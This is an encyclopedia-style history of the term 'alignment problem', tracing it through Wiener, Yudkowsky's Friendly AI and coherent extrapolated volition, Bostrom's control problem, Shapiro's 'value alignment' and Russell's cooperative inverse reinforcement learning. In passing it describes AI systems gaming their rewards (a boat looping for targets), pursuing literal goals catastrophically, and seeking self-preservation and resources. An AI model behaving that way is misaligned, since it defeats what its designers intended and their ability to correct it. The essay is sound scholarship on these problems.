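# The Term "Alignment Problem": Who Named It, What It Has Meant and Which Communities Shaped It

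## What the term names, and the groups that first used it

The alignment problem is the difficulty of getting artificial intelligence (AI) systems to act as people intend or value. For example, researchers trained an AI system to play a boat-racing game. They wanted it to finish the race, but they rewarded it for hitting targets along the track. The system learned to drive in a loop and hit the same targets indefinitely, which earned more reward than finishing. It did well by the measure its designers had chosen, but that measure did not match what they wanted.

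A looping boat is harmless, but many of the people who gave the problem its names worried about the same error in machines far more capable than their makers. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) describes an AI that learns to make humans smile and ends up covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces, because those satisfy its goal as well as happy people would.

Researchers disagree about what would count as solving the problem. Burden's *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (2023) calls a system aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular entity, whether a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. Yudkowsky's encyclopedia-style entry *AI alignment* uses the term for the whole research topic of building advanced AI so that running it produces "good outcomes in the real world". An AI that faithfully serves a tyrant is aligned by Burden's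 definition but a failure by Yudkowsky's.

### Idea, phrase and field name

The idea, the phrase and the accepted name of the field can each have an originator, and each requires different evidence. The idea is the problem itself, which a writer can describe in any words, so an old essay can establish priority for it without containing the word "alignment". A phrase such as "value alignment" requires a dated text with that wording. A field name becomes accepted only when other researchers adopt it, so it requires signs that people who did not invent it were using it for their own work.

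Most disputes over credit confuse the origins of the idea, the phrase and the name of the field. Burden, for example, traces the "alignment problem" back to twentieth-century speculation by Alan Turing and the mathematician I. J. Good, which is reasonable as a history of the idea but doesn't explain where the name came from. Yudkowsky credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with coining "value alignment problem", but only for what Yudkowsky calls the primary subproblem, matching an AI's preferences to human ones. That leaves open who named the field. The claims of Russell, Yudkowsky's institute and earlier writers therefore need to be assessed separately on each point.

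### The organisations

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the oldest of the groups in 2000, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It originally aimed to hasten the arrival of advanced AI. As he came to think that such systems could endanger people, the institute shifted its focus to the risks, and in January 2013 it renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's staff and supporters argued about terminology in public on LessWrong, a web forum that Yudkowsky started in 2009, so much of the evidence consists of forum posts and comments.

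The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to study threats to humanity's survival and other large questions about its prospects. The institute had close ties to MIRI, whose executive director at the time, Luke Muehlhauser, wrote *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014) with Bostrom. The paper named the two institutes as those working most directly on the problem. Their staff also wrote technical papers together, which helps explain why the institutes shared so many terms.

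Russell came from the academic mainstream. He is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-wrote a leading AI textbook with Peter Norvig. In 2016 he led the group of academics who founded Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence. OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, was founded in 2015. Paul Christiano, who worked on alignment there, was a link to the older circle, having co-written a 2014 paper on game theory with Yudkowsky and others at MIRI. Russell himself could have coined "alignment" as a name for the problem, but neither organisation could have, because the name came into public use in late 2014, before either existed.

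### Friendly AI

Before 2014 the most established name in these circles was "Friendly AI", which reached the public in 2001. Yudkowsky's mailing-list message *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (2001) announced a first draft of his work on the subject on 18 April. On 3 May Ray Kurzweil's website published a short introduction, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), which defined such an AI as one whose actions are, on the whole, beneficial to humans and humanity, and contrasted it with the hostile machines of *The Matrix* and *Terminator*. The book-length version followed on 15 June.

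In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) defined "Friendly AI" as the production of actions that benefit humans and do not harm them, in systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. He added that the name implied no particular inner mechanism, such as a copy of human friendship instincts, but only "a set of external behaviors that a human would roughly call 'friendly.'" His glossary gave the term three senses: a field of study, an AI that someone designed to be Friendly, and an AI that is in fact Friendly now. He was therefore already proposing the phrase in 2001 as a field name that covered several design methods.

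Many people nevertheless took the term to describe kind motives. The 2009 edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook, in its account of Yudkowsky's work, explained friendliness in passing as "a desire not to harm humans". Muehlhauser and Bostrom, who almost certainly understood the term, described the task as encoding human values into an AI's utility function, the numerical scoring of outcomes that such a system tries to maximise.

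*Creating Friendly AI: The Analysis and Design of Benevolent Goal Architectures* (2001) defined Friendly AI without specifying how to achieve it, but its design rules narrowed the options. Yudkowsky excluded solutions that depended on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because he expected them to fail in the long run. He also advised designers to assume that nobody could constrain an AI by force. "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost," he wrote. Since designers could not rely on confinement, they had to focus on the AI's goals.

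Yudkowsky's main device for this was to have the AI treat its goals as probabilistic guesses about something outside itself, labelled "Friendliness", rather than simply to program in kindness. The AI would take its programmers' statements as evidence about that target. An ordinary goal-directed program treats its goal as correct by definition, but such an AI has a reason to accept correction, because a correction improves its guess. Russell's Berkeley centre later studied a related idea, that a machine uncertain about human preferences has an incentive to let people switch it off.

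Credit for the older name, "Friendly AI", is also slightly uncertain. The dated documents from 2001 are Yudkowsky's, but Arbital, an online encyclopedia project to which he contributed, lists Bostrom in its pages on *AI alignment* as "secretly the inventor of Friendly AI". That may be a joke, and it is unclear whether it refers to the idea or the words.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In May 2004, Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition to answer a question that the word "friendly" leaves open: what should an AI try to bring about when people disagree, or are mistaken about what would please them? His first example is a man named Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Anyone who gives him box A follows his decision but leaves him without the diamond. Yudkowsky uses "volition"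 to mean what Fred would choose if he knew the facts, which is box B.

An AI would have to carry the reasoning much further than a helpful friend could. It would work out what humanity would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster", were more the people we would like to be and had grown up further together, and it would act where those extrapolated wishes agreed. A strong, clear preference held by a tenth of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. Preventing something should take less agreement than steering humanity into one specific future. If the extrapolation became too chaotic, a young Friendly AI was to leave the question pending and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down in a controlled way, rather than guess.

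Muehlhauser and Bostrom probably gave the best short argument against permanently fixing our current values in a powerful AI. If the ancient Greeks had built the first powerful AI and fixed their own values in it, we would regard the result as a tragedy, because we think morality has improved since then. Our own values presumably have faults too, so fixing them in an AI would be the same mistake.

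Burden points out that the proposal for coherent extrapolated volition does not settle how much agreement counts as coherence, and describes it as more a design philosophy than a blueprint. In a 2012 LessWrong discussion under the post *Work harder on tabooing “Friendly AI”*, a participant argued that Friendly AI would be impossible, and perhaps incoherent as a concept, if two conditions held. The first was that no superintelligent AI could benefit humanity without something like coherent extrapolated volition, and the second was that nobody could ever make sense of combining and extrapolating human values. The post's complaint was that people were using “Friendly AI” in several conflicting senses.

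Yudkowsky divided the problem into three tasks: keeping a goal stable in a system that rewrites itself, choosing something nice for the system to do, and designing a framework for goals that does not automatically wipe out the human species. He thought the third task, which the smiley faces illustrate, was the hardest, and he warned readers not to think the second was. In his view, a designer's good intentions would make no difference to the outcome until someone solved the technical side, and "arguing about Friendliness" was "easy, fun, and distracting". "Friendly AI" thus covered both a question about values and an engineering question about making a machine pursue any intended goal at all, and "alignment" inherited both.

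### The control problem

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the subject a plainer name, the "control problem", and a much larger audience. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. The control problem is how to control what such a system does. In *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014), part of a series on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, the philosopher John Danaher stressed that the problem belongs to the engineers who create a superintelligence, or more exactly the system that turns into one.

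The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) also carried an earlier instalment, which sets out the structure of the problem. In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when one party relies on another to act for it and their interests may differ, as when an owner relies on a manager. Bostrom treats the control problem as an unusual case in which the agent is a machine that its principals have built and that may be much cleverer than they are. He divides the remedies into capability control, which limits what the system can do, for instance by confining it, and motivation selection, which shapes its goals.

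The control problem therefore allows more kinds of solution than *Creating Friendly AI* did, because limits on the machine also count. The term sounds less ambitious than "Friendly AI", since it suggests mainly a machine that does no harm rather than one that does enormous good. Even some people whom the book did not persuade used the term. *Don't worry about superintelligence*, an article in a journal of the same institute, adopts it but argues that it is rational to assume that we will solve the control problem, and that fear of very improbable disasters should not delay the benefits of AI.

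### Why people wanted another name

In 2014, Muehlhauser went through the possible names in *Some alternatives to “Friendly AI”*, a post that he shared with LessWrong. He wrote that "Friendly AI" was already established, but that it sounded whimsical for a serious research programme and might suggest that MIRI was trying to build C-3PO from *Star Wars*. Commenters reported similar problems. One, who discussed AI risk with parts of the British government, called the name an albatross and said he could not use it there without undermining his own case. Another had found that people took it to mean an AI that is your friend, or one that obeys orders.

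"Control" had the opposite fault. Muehlhauser thought it more believable to outsiders, because it suggests containment, which sounds feasible, but it might provoke the charge that researchers meant to enslave conscious machines. "Ethical AGI" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most human intellectual work) sounded too philosophical, and made choosing the goal seem like most of the work. "Beneficial AGI" brought to mind cranks writing about niceness without any mathematics. "High-assurance AGI" used an engineering term for systems built from the ground up for unusual reliability, such as autopilots, and he feared that AI researchers would hear it as "Totally safe all-powerful demon lord."

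He settled, without enthusiasm, on "AGI safety". A long reply, evidently by Yudkowsky, objected to "safe AI" on two grounds. The word "safe" suggests adding a safety module to an otherwise sound machine, when in his view almost any self-improving AI would be lethal unless its designers built it from the start around something very close to human values. It would also put off technology enthusiasts, who had watched campaigners use "safety" against nuclear power and genetically modified crops and had come to associate the word with demands for unlimited spending on tiny risks. He explained that "Friendly AI" was meant "to just not sound like anything", and that a replacement with Greek or Latin roots might do the same. Muehlhauser answered that "computer security" offends nobody although no computer is perfectly secure. He added that MIRI lacked brilliant researchers, and that an in-house name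 made them harder to attract.

Muehlhauser worried about how the name would sound to academics and officials, and Yudkowsky about what it would imply about the work. Yudkowsky later argued for "alignment" on the same grounds. He wrote that "control problem" can sound adversarial, as if the AI were a rocket already pointing the wrong way and someone had to wrestle with it. He also argued that "AI safety" makes good outcomes sound like an extra, though engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety" for building bridges that stay up. He meant "alignment" to convey only that a rocket, once built, has to be pointed somewhere.

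Muehlhauser does not include "alignment" among the candidate terms in his post, which he ends by wishing he knew of some better options. MIRI was using the word in print by December 2014.

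## The case that no one person originated it: uses before 2014

The mathematician Norbert Wiener clearly described the problem in 1960, 54 years before MIRI began using "alignment" in print in late 2014. The word "alignment" on its own had been spreading through academic writing since the 1970s, and two researchers used the phrase "value alignment" about AI agents in 2002.

### Wiener's warning

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, set out to refute the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. He adapted the article, published in *Science* on 6 May, from a lecture he gave in Chicago the previous December.

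His main evidence was IBM's work on checkers. A simple game-playing program scores each possible move using fixed weights for factors such as pieces gained and mobility, then plays the move with the highest total. A learning program also periodically reviews past games, works out which weights would have best fitted the wins, and uses those from then on. After 10 to 20 hours of this, such a program could beat its programmer, who had chosen every factor it could consider but could not foresee its tactics.

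Wiener's second point was that people may take much longer to understand what a machine is doing than the machine takes to do it, so their criticism can come too late to matter. If an owner programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity, Wiener wrote, he may go bankrupt under a mass of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The factory in this example isn't intelligent and follows its program, but the program doesn't match what the owner wanted.

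The same mistake could do far more harm in war. Wiener thought it quite likely that governments would use learning machines to program the launch of a push-button war. Such a machine would have to learn from a war game, because enough real wars of that kind to train it would probably wipe out humanity. If the game's rules for victory differ from what a country wants, the machine may win on points and sacrifice the country's survival. Wiener compared this to stories in which magic grants a wish literally. In "The Monkey's Paw", by W. W. Jacobs, a man wishes for £200 and receives it from his son's employer after machinery has killed the son.

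Wiener expected bad results wherever "two agencies essentially foreign to each other" pursue a common purpose without fully communicating what it is. If people cannot interfere with a machine once they have started it, he argued, they need to check beforehand that they have given it "the purpose which we really desire", rather than a "colorful imitation" of that purpose.

Wiener warned of disaster only if the machine's purpose is wrong and nobody can step in. Later writers disagreed about which of these conditions to work on. Yudkowsky's 2001 design rules relied only on getting the purpose right, while Bostrom's control problem covers both. Wiener was also not hopeful that intelligent machines would obey. He compared the intelligent machine to a Greek philosopher enslaved by a less intelligent Roman, and observed that complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together.

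Arthur Samuel, who wrote IBM's checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote, in a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*. He argued that any intentions a machine seems to show are the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones that follow from rules the programmer specified. That is true of the bottle factory, but it doesn't protect the owner. Wiener's examples require only a programmer who has not worked out the consequences of his own instructions, not a machine with a will, and Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" allow for that.

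Modern writers recognise the problem in Wiener's article. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) credit him with a version of the challenge of value alignment. A LessWrong member wrote in *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"* of being struck by how strongly the article overlapped with the forum's discussions of AI risk, which suggests that this member, at least, had learned those ideas elsewhere.

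The Victorian novelist Samuel Butler, whom Wiener cites, had already predicted that machines might take control of mankind. Wiener's contribution was to explain the harm as the result of a badly stated purpose. This gives him a strong claim to the idea but not to the phrase, because he never uses the word "alignment" in the article.

### "User-agent value alignment"

The phrase is in the title of a symposium paper by Daniel Shapiro and Ross Shachter, *User-agent value alignment* (2002). Shapiro came to AI partly through the study of management. *Daniel Shapiro*, a profile from the systems engineering research centre SERC, lists a Stanford doctorate in management science and a master's degree in AI from MIT. So his paper with Shachter started from the principal-agent problem, an idea from economics that Bostrom applied to superintelligence twelve years later.

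The problem arises because an owner cannot watch a manager all day, and no contract covers every situation. The manager usually knows things that the owner does not. An essay on AI agents in the Network Law Review describes the standard treatment as constrained optimisation, in which the principal does as well as possible given imperfect monitoring and control. In practice that often means giving the manager an incentive, such as a share of the profits, to do what the owner would want.

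In Shapiro and Shachter's account, the principal and agent have different values and also lack "a common problem frame". An owner and a manager both know what a customer or a theft is, but a machine can sense and do only a limited set of things, and its user may care about something it cannot represent. An incentive cannot work if it depends on something the agent cannot detect. For instance, a passenger may want to arrive unshaken, while the car's software registers only speeds and distances.

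Designers of machines have an advantage over employers because they can write the agent's preferences themselves. The difficulty is in expressing what the user values in terms the machine can sense. Shapiro and Shachter identified conditions that the two parties must meet before the user can trust the machine. Their proof that designers can always create those conditions includes a procedure for doing so.

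Shapiro and Gervasio explained the result a year later in *Adaptive Interfaces for Value-Driven Agents* (2003) and traced it to Shapiro's 2001 doctoral thesis. The result concerns two kinds of alignment. In "structural value alignment", the agent can affect the user's utility only through features that also count in the agent's own reward. In "functional value alignment", the agent always chooses the action the user would prefer. If an agent has the first, the second can be achieved by adjusting the numbers in its reward.

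Their driving experiments include a case that the structural condition rules out. On a simulated three-lane freeway, the researchers gave one driving program four different reward functions and let each version learn. The "goldfish driver" lost reward whenever it braked, sped up or changed lanes, as if it had a fishbowl on board. It learned to avoid manoeuvres, but it also had the shortest following distance of the four, because a car that avoids changing speed tends to creep up on the car in front. A passenger who hates tailgating would not be structurally aligned with this driver, because its actions affect the passenger through following distance, which is not part of its reward.

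The step from structure to function takes one line of probability. Let x stand for everything that the agent's reward depends on, and U for the user's utility. Structural alignment means that, given x, the agent's choice of action makes no further difference to the expected value of U. The designers then set the reward for each x to the utility that the user can expect in that situation:

R(x) = E[U | x]

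For any action a, the agent's expected reward E[R(x) | a] now equals the user's expected utility E[U | a]. The two therefore rank the available actions in the same order, so the action that is best by the agent's measure is also best for the user.

To build such an agent, designers first equip it to sense surrogates, which are features that stand in for the things the user cares about. For example, time to impact might stand in for a passenger's fear of a crash. The designers then run experiments to assess the user's expected utility for each situation the agent can perceive. This procedure can always succeed because, in the worst case, x can include every action and observation of the agent. Since an agent affects the world only through its actions, the reward would then account for every way it could affect the user.

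The worst case also requires the most work. The driving agent had six basic actions, which makes about 60 million possible sequences of ten actions, without counting what the agent might observe along the way. Shapiro and Gervasio acknowledged that the assessment "can become quite large" without good surrogates and said they were looking for ways to reduce it. The proof therefore establishes that alignment in this sense is always possible, but not that it is practical.

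In return, designers would get what Shapiro and Gervasio called the "be all you can be" guarantee. An aligned agent will do everything it can to maximise the user's utility, and the designers know this before they release it to learn on its own. Shapiro and Gervasio hoped the guarantee would make people more willing to trust highly autonomous agents. As well as using rewards, their driving program fixed which actions were allowed, so even a "reckless driver" rewarded for near misses could not ram the car ahead.

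The proof takes for granted much of what later researchers found hard. It assumes a user with a definite utility function that experiments can measure, and it has no procedure for users who disagree. Yudkowsky took up that question two years later in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. The proof still explains some familiar failures exactly. The boat that circled for targets violated the structural condition because its route determined whether it finished the race, but finishing did not count in its reward.

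A further paper, at a 2004 symposium held by AAAI, the main American association of AI researchers, on people working with autonomous systems over long periods, turned the theory into a method for building agents. People hesitate to deploy autonomous systems because they seem risky, and engineers usually respond by improving the systems' skills. The 2004 paper treated this as a communication problem, in which the agent needs a better representation of the user's interests so that its choices do not have unintended effects. Its stated goal was to align agents' objective functions with human utility, which would be accepted today as a definition of AI alignment.

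These authors used "value alignment" as a general term, and meant by it roughly what Russell's readers would mean after 2014. Shapiro and Gervasio wrote that their approach could turn the checking of an agent's behaviour into "a discourse about value alignment".

Their colleagues did not adopt it as the name of a field. The first paper appeared at AAAI's 2002 symposium *Safe Learning Agents*, whose contents page lists ten papers, on subjects from the control of reinforcement learning to safe learning in primates. Seven of the titles include the word "safe", and only Shapiro and Shachter's includes "alignment".

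### An ordinary word

Two July 2025 posts by the linguist Mark Liberman suggest that "alignment" may not have needed an inventor. The first, Language Log's *Alignment*, began with a call for papers on AI alignment from AAAI. The call reminded him of Aligning Research to Impact Autism, a programme he had advised, which belonged to a Coalition for Aligning Science. He concluded that "alignment" was an old word that had been acquiring new and broader uses for decades. A reader who worked in the technology industry gave another example, a manager's reassurance that "I am totally aligned with you".

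Liberman suspected that the fantasy game Dungeons & Dragons had contributed to the word's wider popularity, but he had no evidence that any AI researcher took the term from it. The original 1974 edition had players choose whether a character was lawful, neutral or chaotic, and the game soon added a second scale from good to evil, which made nine possible "alignments". In this usage alignment is a character's moral outlook, whether good or evil, while AI researchers use the word for a relation between a system and the people it is supposed to serve. A commenter on Liberman's second post traced the game's term to an earlier wargame, Chainmail, where it meant the side a creature would fight on, which is closer to the AI sense.

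He also counted search results for academic writing that contained the word "alignment", which rose about 64-fold, from 19,000 for 1970–1974 to 1.22 million for 2010–2014. To check whether the database had simply grown, he counted results for the word "results", which rose less than fourfold over the same period. "Alignment" had therefore become much more common relative to the rest of the literature well before it was the name of an AI problem.

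Liberman described the counts as a quick scan, and they cover every sense of the word, including the alignment of genetic sequences and of wheels. The count for "alignment" fell to 967,000 for 2020–2024, while the count for "results" more than doubled. The AI sense was spreading in those years, so the totals are almost no use for tracking it. They do support the claim that "alignment" was a natural word for an academic to use in 2014.

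A commenter replied that the application to AI came from Yudkowsky or someone in his circle. Liberman agreed, but in Language Log's *Interpersonal and socio-cultural alignment* he pointed to an older parallel. In 1976 the sociologists Randall Stokes and John Hewitt published "Aligning actions", about the apologies, excuses, disclaimers and explanations of motive that people offer when something in a social situation has gone wrong. They argued that such talk aligns in two senses: it fits one person's conduct to another's so that they can act together, and it maintains the connection between what people do and what their culture expects of them. Liberman thought the cultural sense was exactly what people now mean by AI alignment, "or so it seems to me".

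He overstates the match. Both uses involve comparing conduct with a standard that other people hold, but the sociologists were mostly studying how people repair the relation between the two by talking. A guest who apologises for arriving late has performed an aligning action despite still being late, but an AI system that politely explained why it had circled for targets would be no better aligned.

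Liberman looked for a connection between Yudkowsky and the sociologists and found none. Yudkowsky's 2016 talk on the alignment problem does not cite them, and Liberman found no reference to them in a quick look through his other publications. The published talk is a transcript without a bibliography, so the missing citation proves little. Liberman guessed that Yudkowsky took the word from ordinary intellectual discussion. The recollections in *When was the term AI alignment coined*, a LessWrong discussion, are consistent with that. One contributor remembered earlier MIRI papers that occasionally described AI as "aligned with human values", as one wording among many.

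### Earlier use or source

An earlier use of a phrase is a source only if later writers drew on it, directly or through other people. Shapiro and Shachter certainly used "value alignment" earlier, in their 2002 paper, but no document found so far links them to the people who brought the phrase into common use in 2014.

The paper had few readers who could spread the phrase, and by one later count it had only 18 citations. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and found that the field "started publishing in earnest around 2015". They searched a single database, kept only computer science papers in English and filtered further for relevance, so they could easily have missed a symposium report. They would have been less likely to miss an active tradition that used the phrase throughout the intervening years. They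 did find older work on the same problem under other names, mostly in machine ethics, and they call a book by Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen one of the earliest reviews of how to embed human values in AI. That work strengthens the part of the case that rests on Wiener, that the problem belonged to no one person, but it doesn't help explain the phrase.

Low citation counts do not rule out influence, since one reader would have been enough. Shapiro worked in the same profession as Russell and was based in Palo Alto, across the bay from Russell's university. But this shows only that Russell had the opportunity to encounter Shapiro's work, as did thousands of other researchers.

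Similar content is weaker evidence of borrowing than it seems, because anyone who knows some economics could easily think of the principal-agent comparison. Bostrom used it in 2014, and a later Berkeley dissertation is titled *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*. LaCroix's *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) uses the framework again, and its title repeats Shapiro's phrase "structural value alignment". Nobody could tell from the phrase alone whether LaCroix had read Shapiro or had combined three common terms independently. "Value alignment" is shorter and plainer, and two people could easily have arrived at it separately.

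Better evidence would be a citation of the 2002 paper in something Russell or MIRI wrote around 2014, or a draft, letter or reading list that mentions it. A participant's memory of reading the paper would also be evidence, but weaker, since people often misremember where they came across a phrase. The memories that have surfaced are of later events. In the LessWrong discussion, a contributor who had been involved in MIRI's choice of wording recalled that Russell suggested "alignment" to the institute in 2014, but did not say where Russell had got it.

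## The case that Stuart Russell named it

Russell used the phrase "the value alignment problem" in print in November 2014, a few weeks before MIRI first used "aligned" as a technical term in public. People at MIRI also remember him suggesting the word to them privately that year. He has since reportedly denied coining it.

### "Of Myths and Moonshine"

Russell used the phrase in a comment on Edge, a website where scientists and writers debate set topics. Lanier (2014), in *The Myth Of AI*, had argued that the fear of intelligent machines resembled a religious belief and distracted people from practical harms. Edge's editor, John Brockman, invited replies of up to 500 words, and Russell was one of eighteen respondents. He called his reply "Of Myths and Moonshine", after the physicist Ernest Rutherford's remark in 1933 that hopes of getting energy from atoms were "moonshine". By one historian's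 account, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day.

Russell worried about machines that make very good decisions in pursuit of the wrong thing. A designer gives the machine a utility function, but that function "may not be perfectly aligned with the values of the human race", and those values are hard to pin down. A capable machine will also try to stay in existence and acquire resources, because both help with almost any task.

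Russell also gave a mathematical reason to expect trouble. If a system's objective depends on only some of the quantities it controls, the system will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care a great deal about one of those. In a mild case, the "goldfish driver" in Shapiro's freeway experiments tailgated because its reward ignored following distance.

Russell concluded that the field should change its goal from pure intelligence to intelligence "provably aligned with human values". Researchers would have to "solve the value alignment problem even for relatively unintelligent AI systems" that work around people. The Future of Humanity Institute quoted both passages in a news item, so there is little doubt about the wording.

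The text shows that Russell used the phrase, but not that he invented it. He writes "the value alignment problem" without quotation marks or a definition, as if readers would already know the phrase or could work out its meaning from the preceding sentences. People who introduce a term usually draw attention to it, though a writer limited to 500 words might not.

The reactions suggest that the phrase was new to at least some readers. A LessWrong post reprinted the comment under a headline that began with Russell's name and called the subject the "AI value alignment problem". One reader recommended those words to MIRI as a "branding suggestion". He thought companies would take more interest in an institute that kept an AI's goals stable than in one that worried about the fate of humanity. By contrast, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, which Russell advised, left the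 phrase out of its report of 8 December, *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014), and kept only his wording about intelligence "provably aligned with human values".

Russell's comment went up later than most of the others. MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) had answered some of the contributors on 18 November, and a LessWrong reader regretted that Russell's reply had missed the early traffic. MIRI's unpublished drafts had switched from "Friendly AI" to "aligned AI" by 20 November, so MIRI may have adopted the word before Russell's comment appeared, in which case it got the word some other way.

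### Value alignment among Russell's other terms

Russell kept using the phrase, but as the name of one line of research. In the slides for his January 2015 talk, *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, the heading "Value misalignment" covers instructions that a machine might carry out disastrously, such as "Make paper clips" and "Cure cancer". "Value alignment" covers methods by which a machine could learn what people want. Sealing a machine off from the world, or restricting it to answering questions, comes under a separate heading. Russell called his overall proposal "provably beneficial AI", and he called the difficulty "the problem of control" when he urged his audience to start early.

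In a later piece for Edge, Russell explained why the field had neglected the subject. AI researchers, like economists and statisticians, took the utility function as given and worked on maximising it. If the results were terrible, they blamed the function and not the system. He found this excuse strange because we expect people to learn what is desirable as well as how to get it. He credited Bostrom and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, among others, with explaining the danger of "value misalignment", so he was not claiming the idea for himself.

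The same piece contains an example that he and his colleagues would use again. A household robot watches its owner make coffee in the morning and learns that coffee is desirable in some circumstances. The robot should learn what its owner wants and help, without coming to want coffee for itself.

Other people soon linked the phrase to Russell. After a conference on beneficial AI, the political scientists' blog Duck of Minerva quoted the 2014 comment and linked the name "Value Alignment Problem" to him in *the value alignment problems problem* (2017). A project page of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence states that Russell "has called this the value alignment problem", which is accurate whether or not he was the first. Russell himself was vaguer about who named it. In a public talk, he retold the story of King Midas, whose wish turned his food and family to gold, and added,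 "In modern terms, we call this 'the value alignment problem.'"

### Value alignment as a game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined the phrase mathematically. Russell was one of its four authors, all at Berkeley. The method's name already appears in the January 2015 slides.

It builds on inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell had helped to develop since 1998. An ordinary reinforcement learner is given a reward function and works out how to behave, whereas an inverse one infers the reward function by watching a person, on the assumption that the person's behaviour is close to the best way of getting what they want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two flaws in this as a route to value alignment. The first, which is easy to fix, is that the robot might adopt the person's reward function as its own and try to get coffee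 for itself. The more serious flaw is that watching an expert is often a bad way to learn. Someone making coffee efficiently has no reason to show the robot where the spare coffee is, or what to do if the pot stays on the heat too long.

They therefore defined the problem as a game with two players, a human H and a robot R. It consists of:

- a set of world states S, and a set of actions for each player;
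- a rule T that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions;
- a set Θ of possible preferences, and a reward function R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) that depends on the state s, both actions and the human's actual preferences θ;
- a probability distribution P₀ over starting states and preferences, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

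At the start, chance selects a state and a θ. The human sees θ and the robot does not, though both know how likely each possibility was. At every step the players observe the state, act, see what the other did and receive the same reward. The best pair of strategies is the one that maximises the expected total

E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ) ]

The robot's payoff is the human's actual reward, so the two never have conflicting interests. They differ only in what they know, so the human gains by teaching and the robot by learning, even though nobody programmed either behavior.

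### Paperclips and staples

An example from the paper shows why this differs from watching an expert. A woman and her robot make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ to her and each staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. At the start, the robot considers every value of θ equally likely. She goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

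Suppose θ is 0.49, so she values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. If she considers only her own turn, she makes two staples, worth 1.02 to her. A robot that expects this kind of expert behaviour learns only that θ is below 0.5. The remaining possible values average 0.25, so the robot concludes that she much prefers staples and makes 90 of them. Those are worth 45.9 to her, which brings the total to 46.92.

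She can do better by making one of each. This is worth 1.00 to her, 0.02 less than she could have got, but it shows the robot that she has almost no preference between the two. The robot then makes 50 of each, which is worth another 50 to her, for a total of 51.

By the same comparison, the signal is worth sending when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.446 and 0.554. Two staples followed by 90 more give her 92(1 − θ), while an even split throughout gives her 51 whatever her preference, so the even split is better once θ is above 41/92. The upper limit follows by symmetry. An expert who ignored the robot would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

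Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested a larger version in which a simulated person steers a robot around a grid and the robot then has to act alone. Across 500 randomly drawn sets of preferences, demonstrations designed to teach the robot did better than expert demonstrations on every measure they used, including how much reward the robot lost by misjudging what the person wanted.

This defines the problem but only partly solves it. The best pair of strategies assumes that the human and the robot can agree on a joint plan beforehand, which the paper concedes is "clearly infeasible in reality". The paper also considers only one human and leaves groups of people with competing aims to later work, though that difficulty motivated coherent extrapolated volition.

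### The paper as evidence about the name

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues claim to have formally defined the value alignment problem, but not to have named it. They quote Wiener's 1960 warning about the purpose put into the machine and call it one of the earliest explanations of what goes wrong when a powerful system has an incorrect objective. They then refer to "this value alignment problem" without citing a source for the phrase.

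Shapiro and Shachter had used the phrase in 2002, but Russell's paper does not cite them, which makes it less likely that he knew their work well and took the phrase from it. Their work would fit naturally in the paper's passage on the principal-agent problem, which cites a 1975 article on misplaced incentives, a 1976 article on the theory of the firm and a survey of incentives in organisations. The passage also makes a point close to theirs, that designers who knew the right reward function could simply program it in. The omission is not conclusive, because a researcher can forget where he met a phrase, and Russell had three co-authors who may have chosen the citations.

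Later researchers could cite the 2016 paper for the phrase. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which showed how to solve such games faster, cites both it and Bostrom's book for "value alignment", although Bostrom called the subject the "control problem". Anyone who followed those citations back would miss Russell's comment on Edge. The phrase also stayed in use after the name of the method changed. Filan (2021), interviewing Hadfield-Menell for a podcast, called the games "assistance games" but still gave "the value alignment problem" as the subject of the research.

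### The conversation in 2014

The claim that Russell gave MIRI the word rests mainly on Rob Bensinger, a MIRI employee. In the LessWrong discussion of the term's origin, he recalled that Russell had suggested the term to MIRI in 2014, before anyone was using it publicly. MIRI then chose "alignment" over "value alignment" because it did not want people to think that teaching a machine human values was the whole problem.

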